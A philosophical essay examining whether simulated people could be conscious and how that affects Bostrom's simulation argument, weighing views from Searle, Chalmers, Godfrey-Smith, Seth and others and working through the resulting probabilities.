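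Godfrey-Smith also thinks that the brain's large-scale electrical oscillations may be part of the basis of experience. In these oscillations, charged particles called ions move rhythmically across neurons' membranes, often too weakly to make the neurons fire. Drawing on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies, he suggests that the oscillations affect when neurons fire, and that the firing also affects the oscillations. If a neuron fires slightly later, it may contribute to the activity of a different group of cells. A computer could store numbers representing the oscillations and update them very quickly, but he holds that this would only represent the process, and that consciousness would require a physical version of it.

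Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, so human behaviour can't depend on perfect timing. A simulated person need only work as some possible human being might, not match an actual brain exactly. The replacement argument doesn't need identical behaviour either, only that the patients go on behaving like people and don't start reporting that their experiences are fading.

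As for the oscillations, Chalmers says that the parts of a computer affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the structure of the brain's dynamics, not only represent it. He thinks the real disagreement is about how abstractly one can describe those dynamics without leaving out something necessary for consciousness. He favours functionalism but considers biological views a serious possibility.

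Chalmers's point about noise is a good answer to worries about millisecond timing, but it doesn't show that the physical oscillations are dispensable. In the 1995 paper, he said that if glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons, turned out to matter to how the brain works, they would count as components and artificial parts would replace them too. He could treat the oscillations similarly, by adding devices that had the same effects on neurons. Godfrey-Smith could still insist that the movement of ions matters in itself, apart from those effects. The fading argument would then apply again, because the devices would preserve the patient's behaviour without the movement of ions.

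Chalmers suggests that neuron replacement may become possible in the coming decades and provide evidence about whether consciousness would be preserved. It could show whether Godfrey-Smith is right that replacing neurons would change behaviour. But unchanged behaviour would not rule out the outcome Searle describes, in which the patient's consciousness fades while they keep reporting that all is well.

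Seth goes further than Godfrey-Smith and says in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that perfect silicon replacements are impossible, so the thought experiment starts from an impossible premise. He cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. He argues that engineers would have to invent a silicon metabolism to replace such a neuron perfectly. He also gives an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by spreading freely through cell membranes, and artificial neurons would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places.

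The waste example is less decisive than Seth suggests. A chip could calculate when waste would have built up in the original neuron and fire at that moment, without producing any waste. The nitric oxide example shows that the calculations might be enormous, but not that they are impossible. Still, nobody has shown that a chip could reproduce everything a neuron does, and Seth sees little use in imagining such a chip if there are good reasons to think it is physically impossible.

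In 1995, Chalmers considered the possibility that silicon couldn't do a neuron's job. He said his principle would still hold, because it applies only to systems that do have the same organisation. But if computers can't reproduce the brain's organisation, the principle doesn't apply to the people in an ancestor-simulation, and Bostrom would have to rely on the claim that an approximate copy is enough for consciousness.

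### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for a different view. For Searle, anything with the relevant causal powers could be conscious, whether or not it was alive. Seth holds that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His view would rule out consciousness in a non-living artificial nervous system, which Searle accepted as a possibility. Neither of them holds that conscious things must be carbon-based, and Seth accepts that a conscious machine might be possible if it were in some relevant sense alive.

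Seth also offers an account of why life should matter, whereas Searle left open which processes in the brain produce consciousness. On Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. We perceive its best guess. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and help to keep variables such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks that we experience this regulation as emotion and mood. He traces it down to individual cells, which continually rebuild themselves to stay alive, and he doubts that anyone could separate the brain's predictions from this living material.

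This would exclude simulated people even if the simulation included every cell in their bodies. Their simulated metabolism would not keep anything alive.

Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that he holds a minority view. He gives some weight to the fact that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all of these things are also made of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't conclude that carbon is necessary. His account of emotion gives a better reason to connect consciousness with life. It may explain why human experience feels as it does, but a functionalist can accept this and still think that a system without a metabolism could have experiences.

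### From a silicon brain to a simulated one

The replacement argument ends with a robot whose chips are connected the same way as neurons. Bostrom's simulated people are different, because their brains exist only as part of a program running on a computer. Chalmers tries to extend the argument to such brains with another series of small changes. Tiny people replace the neurons, each doing one neuron's job. Some then take over others' neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. The result resembles Searle's Chinese room and a computer with one processor and a large memory. Chalmers thinks this system would be conscious if it preserved the brain's causal organisation.

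In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) gives reasons to doubt that an ordinary computer preserves the brain's organisation. He grants, for the sake of argument, that anything with the right structure would be conscious, whatever it was made of, but he denies that a computer has that structure just because it simulates a brain accurately.

Suppose the computer prints a description of the simulated brain at each moment. One can then match each state of the whole computer to the brain state it describes, and the computer's states will occur in the same order as the brain's. This is enough for scientists to make predictions with the simulation. But Beisbart argues that the parts of the computer don't correspond to the parts of the brain. The computer may store the value for a particular neuron in different places at different times. Even if it always uses the same place, that value changes because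 of a few other stored values and the program's instructions, and nothing in the brain corresponds to those instructions.

Beisbart adds that a computer simulating a brain works physically in much the same way as one simulating a galaxy. If the first is conscious because of its ordinary physical properties, the second should be conscious too. He finds it implausible that consciousness would depend on whether a computer's states represent conscious brain states, because the states that do needn't have any natural physical property in common.

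A matching sequence of whole states is not enough on Chalmers's account of implementation either, because the separate components must also correspond and depend on one another in the right way. Beisbart says a general-purpose computer and a brain don't match in this way, at least if their components have to be natural ones.

A small example shows where the two disagree. Suppose neuron C fires whenever neurons A and B have both just fired. In the simulation, the processor reads the stored values for A and B, adds them, compares the total with a threshold and stores a 1 for C. If the value for A had been 0, the value for C would have been 0 too. As long as each neuron has a fixed place in memory, the values depend on one another as Chalmers requires. He doesn't require one component to act on another without a processor in between.

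Beisbart's point about storage therefore depends on how engineers design the software, and they could give every neuron a fixed location. His point about the processor is harder to avoid, because the same processor handles every interaction in the computer, while in a brain A and B act on C through their own connections. Chalmers can appeal to his series of cases with tiny people and argue that if experience faded as each person took over more neurons, the subject of some intermediate case would be as badly mistaken as Joe. But this is less persuasive than the original argument, because the physical route by which the neurons affect one another changes along the series. Chalmers therefore can't assume that everything relevant to consciousness has stayed the same.

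Beisbart's objection doesn't apply to special hardware with parts connected like neurons. He sets such machines aside because they are harder to build, and because the simulated environment would need a general-purpose computer anyway. An advanced civilisation could use brain-like hardware for the people and ordinary computers for their surroundings. If Beisbart is right, Bostrom could not count every accurate simulation of a brain as an observer, and the number of conscious simulated people would depend on how many civilisations chose to build brain-like hardware.

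## What remains of the argument if simulated people are not conscious

Bostrom's formula counts every simulated person as an observer. To allow for simulated people who have no experiences, let q be the fraction of simulated people who are conscious. The formula then becomes:

f_sim = q f_P f_I N_I / (q f_P f_I N_I + 1)

In the earlier example, f_P and f_I were both 0.1 and N_I was a million, which gave 10,000 simulated people for every real one. The result now depends on q:

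| q | Conscious simulated people per real person | f_sim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument still works if many simulated people are unconscious. If there were 10,000 simulated people for every real person and 99 in every 100 of them felt nothing, the conscious ones would still outnumber real people by a hundred to one. Searle's objection is more serious because it applies to everyone whose mind is supposed to consist in running a program. If he is right, none of them are conscious, so q is zero however many simulations are run.

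Even if Searle is wrong, q could be very low. Bostrom's FAQ allows for background characters with no conscious experience, and Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, describes an extreme case in which one simulation contains a billion conscious people and a million other simulations each contain one conscious person and 999,999,999 unconscious ones. That makes q about one in a million. If each interested civilisation in the example ran this mixture of simulations, about 99 per cent of conscious people would be real.

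### A fourth alternative

A large N_I no longer guarantees that one of Bostrom's three alternatives is true, because q could be close to zero. Chalmers proposes a change of this kind in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book on virtual worlds. He lists "Conscious sims are impossible" among the things that could prevent most people from being simulated, along with extinction, lack of interest, and simulators avoiding the creation of conscious people. Bostrom assumes that conscious sims are possible, and Chalmers finds it fairly arbitrary to make some conditions assumptions and others alternatives.

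The revised argument is harder to dispute but less informative. Bostrom held that if we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one, since we would have strong evidence against his first two alternatives. That conclusion doesn't follow once the fourth alternative is added. Our descendants could run a million ancestor-simulations and learn much about f_P and f_I, but they would still need to know whether anyone inside was conscious.

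The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci uses Searle's view against Bostrom in VICE's *Whoa, Dude, We’re Not Inside a Computer Right Now!*. He compares having a mind to breathing, a biological activity that probably depends on particular materials, though he doesn't rule out reproducing consciousness artificially. He attributes to Bostrom a "strong version" of the computational theory of mind. The 2003 paper assumes only a weaker version, but his objection applies to that too. In *A Refutation of the Simulation Argument*, Bruiger (2023) instead rejects the premise on the grounds that a computer has no body and doesn't act for its own purposes.

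### The evidence of one's own consciousness

A pure sim is a simulated person whose brain is itself part of the computer simulation. Someone who agrees with Searle can argue that no pure sim is conscious, that she herself is conscious, and that she is therefore not a pure sim. The argument is valid. Barta (2024), in *Zombies in the Basement?*, quotes Chalmers as writing that if simulations can't be conscious, our own consciousness rules out the pure simulation hypothesis from the start.

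An unconscious copy of this woman would make the same argument, word for word, so her making it gives nobody else a reason to believe that she is conscious. But her own evidence is her experience, which the copy lacks.

The woman can't be one of her unconscious copies, because they have no experiences at all. Chalmers has an example that seems to count against this reasoning. Suppose you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms, and you are looking at a real one. You should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram, because the holograms look exactly the same. This case differs from the woman's because people looking at holograms have the same experience as people looking at zebras, so you could be any of them.

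A harder version of the worry is about how she came to believe that she is conscious. If the same sequence of neuron firings would have produced the same words without any experience, perhaps her experience has nothing to do with her belief. Searle would answer that the copy doesn't believe anything, since it only manipulates symbols. This answer depends on the Chinese room argument, so it won't persuade a functionalist.

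The weak point is the claim that no pure sim is conscious. Barta describes an opposite view, on which only simulated brains are conscious and the people in the outermost world feel nothing. On that view, being conscious would prove that you are simulated. Few people would find this plausible, but it shows that from the fact that you are conscious alone, you can infer only that whatever you are made of can produce consciousness. To infer more, you need a theory of which things can be conscious, and your conclusion can be no more certain than that theory.

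### Studying brains from inside a simulation

A common reply to biological objections is that everything we know about brains comes from this world. If this world is a simulation, neuroscientists have studied only simulated brains, and their findings may not apply in the world that contains the computer.

People have raised a similar problem for Bostrom's own evidence. His estimates of computing power rely on the physics we observe, which might not be the physics of the simulators' world. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true and the simulators' world evidently permits simulations. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value, and the original argument holds. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

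The same method gives a different result for brains. If we are pure sims, then at least some simulated people are conscious, because we are, whatever our neuroscience suggests. Now suppose that we are not in a simulation. Our neuroscience then describes real brains, and if it supports Searle, we should expect simulated people to have no experiences. In that case q is zero, and all three of Bostrom's alternatives may be false.

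The reply is right that studying brains can't, on its own, prove that we aren't simulated. But Bostrom's argument requires a reason to expect large numbers of conscious simulated people, not just the possibility that we are simulated. In the second case, the evidence from neuroscience could remove that reason, and Bostrom can't take our observations of computers at face value while disregarding our observations of brains.

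The reply also affects only part of Searle's position. His claim that human brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes is empirical, and it could be mistaken if the brains we observe are simulated. But he bases his claim that no program is sufficient for a mind on the difference between syntax and semantics, so if that claim is true here, it is also true in the simulators' world, whatever the physics there.

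On Searle's view, the simulators' hardware might still happen to be conscious, but its experiences need not match the simulated person's life. When you touch a hot pan, you feel pain and pull your hand away. If your experiences depended on what some unknown machine was made of, you might just as well have tasted mint. The close fit between our experiences and our lives is some evidence that our experiences don't arise this way, but it isn't evidence against functionalism, which predicts the fit.

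### Biological and artificial brains

Searle's view still allows some people in simulations to be conscious. A biosim is a person with a biological brain that is fed a simulated world, like Neo in *The Matrix*. Biosims would be conscious in the same way as anybody else, so they count toward f_sim. The argument then depends on whether there could be enough of them.

In the example, only one civilisation in a hundred runs simulations. For biosims to make up half of all people, that civilisation would have to support as many biosims as there are people in all hundred real histories. At Bostrom's figure of 100 billion people per history, that comes to ten trillion brains. His planet-sized computer could simulate a whole history in a fraction of a second, whereas a biological brain lives one life in real time.

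Godfrey-Smith argues that only pure sims would take few enough resources to create in large numbers, because biological brains need food and it is hard to turn electricity into a good fuel. Chalmers agrees that pure sims would probably be easier to make in bulk, and says that Bostrom's statistical argument tends to support the hypothesis that we are pure sims.

The resources needed to keep living brains may not rule out their use, however. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so ten trillion brains at once would need some 200 terawatts, roughly ten times what humanity uses today, plus the power needed to keep them alive. A civilisation that could turn planets into computers could probably supply that much power. It would need a strong reason to use living brains, since it could get the same information from unconscious simulations with far fewer resources.

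Producing the right experiences is also difficult. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) gives the examples of a skateboard crash, a hot shower and breathing in smoke. A crash involves jolts, scrapes, tangled limbs and a moment upside down, which affect sensory receptors all over the body. He thinks progress in visual displays makes people underestimate this problem, but he doesn't claim that it is insoluble.

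Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, also conclude that we could probably live in a simulation only as brains in vats, but for reasons other than Searle's. They consider panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or something from which it arises, is a basic property of matter like mass or charge. They also consider panqualityism, the view that qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world and conscious beings experience them. They endorse neither view, but they think both are serious enough to cast doubt on Bostrom's premise.

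Summers and Arvan combine this with evidence that the brain is an analogue computer, which works through continuous changes in physical quantities. The mercury in a thermometer expands, whereas a digital simulation of the thermometer only calculates numbers for the expansion. According to research they cite, the size of a neuron's electrical signal can matter, not only whether the signal occurs, and neurons also influence one another through the electric fields around them. If experience depends on such quantities themselves, a digital simulation would leave it out. An analogue computer might include it, but existing ones work with only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency. Summers and Arvan suspect that an analogue machine able to reproduce all our experiences would simply be a brain.

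They then argue that advanced civilisations would be unlikely to put many brains in vats to live lives like ours. People who enter virtual worlds usually want to be wizards or action heroes, and few would choose a life of routine, illness and bereavement with no way to quit except death. A civilisation that had survived long enough to do this would probably also have made too much moral progress to force such a life on anyone. They call the resulting probability that we live in a simulation "immeasurably small".

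That claim is too strong. Their evidence about video games concerns what people choose for themselves, and doesn't cover researchers who grow brains for an experiment. Their point about moral progress is a guess about societies unlike any we know. And an argument that nobody would want to create such people is a version of Bostrom's second alternative, not an objection to his reasoning. They do give a reason to find that alternative more likely, because creating each conscious person would take so many more resources.

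The inside-the-simulation reply also threatens their argument more than Searle's, because they rely on findings about the brain. They admit that their argument might fail if physicists discovered that our world is digital, but they reply that physicists have not discovered this, and that an analogue brain could in any case be connected to a digital world.

Artificial brains may be a better way to rescue Bostrom's argument. Searle allowed that a manufactured device with the right causal powers would be conscious, and a civilisation could connect such devices to a simulated world. Even if only one simulated person in a hundred had such a brain (q = 0.01), f_sim would still be 0.99. Nobody can say how expensive these brains would be, because nobody knows which of the brain's causal powers they would need.

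### If the premise is only uncertain

So far q has been a known quantity. In practice, most people are unsure whether Searle is right, which is very different from knowing that simulated people aren't conscious.

Suppose your credence in Bostrom's premise is 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that biosims and artificial brains are too rare to matter, and that f_P, f_I and N_I have the values in the example. Then f_sim is 0.9999 if the premise is true and 0 if it is false. Chalmers argues in the appendices that your credence in being simulated should equal the expected value of f_sim, which here is 0.1 × 0.9999 + 0.9 × 0, or about 0.1. So a person who thinks Searle is probably right should still take the possibility of being simulated seriously, if she is confident about the other quantities.

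Following Bostrom's advice to divide credence evenly among his three alternatives gives a lower figure. Someone with 0.9 credence in Searle's view would divide the remaining 0.1 among the three, leaving a credence of about 0.03 in being simulated.

Both calculations assume that your own existence is not evidence for or against the premise. Philosophers disagree about this, and the result depends heavily on who is right. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. You would be one of them whether there were few or many, so your credence in the premise stays at 0.1.

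According to the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, in proportion to their number. If the premise is true, there are 10,001 observers in the example for every one there would be if it were false. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A credence of 0.1 in the premise means odds of 1 to 9.
2. Multiplying by 10,001 gives odds of 10,001 to 9.
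3. Your credence in the premise is now 10,001/10,010, or about 0.999.
4. If the premise is true, 10,000 out of every 10,001 observers are simulated, so your credence in being simulated is 10,000/10,010, which is also about 0.999.

Bostrom's bland indifference principle doesn't tell us which assumption to use, because it applies only once you have a value for f_sim.

The standard objection to self-indication is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two equally well-supported theories of the universe and are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. This follows from self-indication, but most people think the philosopher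 can't know it by reasoning alone. Some defenders of self-indication accept the result, partly because the alternatives also have strange consequences.

Self-indication would have a similar effect on the debate about consciousness. A person who was 99 per cent sure that Searle was right would become 99 per cent sure that he was wrong, without learning anything about brains or computers, only because his opponents' theory implies more minds. Self-indication would also count heavily against Bostrom's first two alternatives, since both imply far fewer observers than the third. Anyone who accepts self-indication therefore has no reason to follow Bostrom's advice to divide confidence roughly evenly among the three.

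Self-sampling can also produce the same probability of 0.999, if you count the wrong population. Suppose you treat yourself as a random draw from all human-like figures, including unconscious ones, and then notice that you are conscious. You were certain to be conscious if the premise is true, but had only one chance in 10,001 if it is false, so the odds again become 10,001 to 9. Searle's supporters can reject this draw, because nobody could have turned out to be an unconscious figure. Bostrom doesn't need the draw either, because he counts only observers.

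Chalmers makes a more cautious calculation in his 2024 reply to Godfrey-Smith. He suggests that even a sceptic should give a credence of at least 10 per cent to the possibility of conscious humanlike sims, and 10 per cent to people outside simulations creating many of them. If these are independent, the credence that most humanlike beings are simulated is 10% × 10% = 1%. Chalmers considers that enough to take the idea seriously, and his own estimate is 25 per cent or more.

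Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10 per cent, at least for experience roughly like ours. But he thinks it far less than 1 per cent likely that anyone would create billions of simulated people in enough detail to include all their showers and skateboard crashes, so his overall credence that we are simulated is well below one in a thousand. He also points out that motive depends on difficulty, since a harder project takes more commitment. His confidence that we aren't simulated therefore comes mostly from doubting that anyone would build the simulations, and much less from doubting that the people inside could be conscious.
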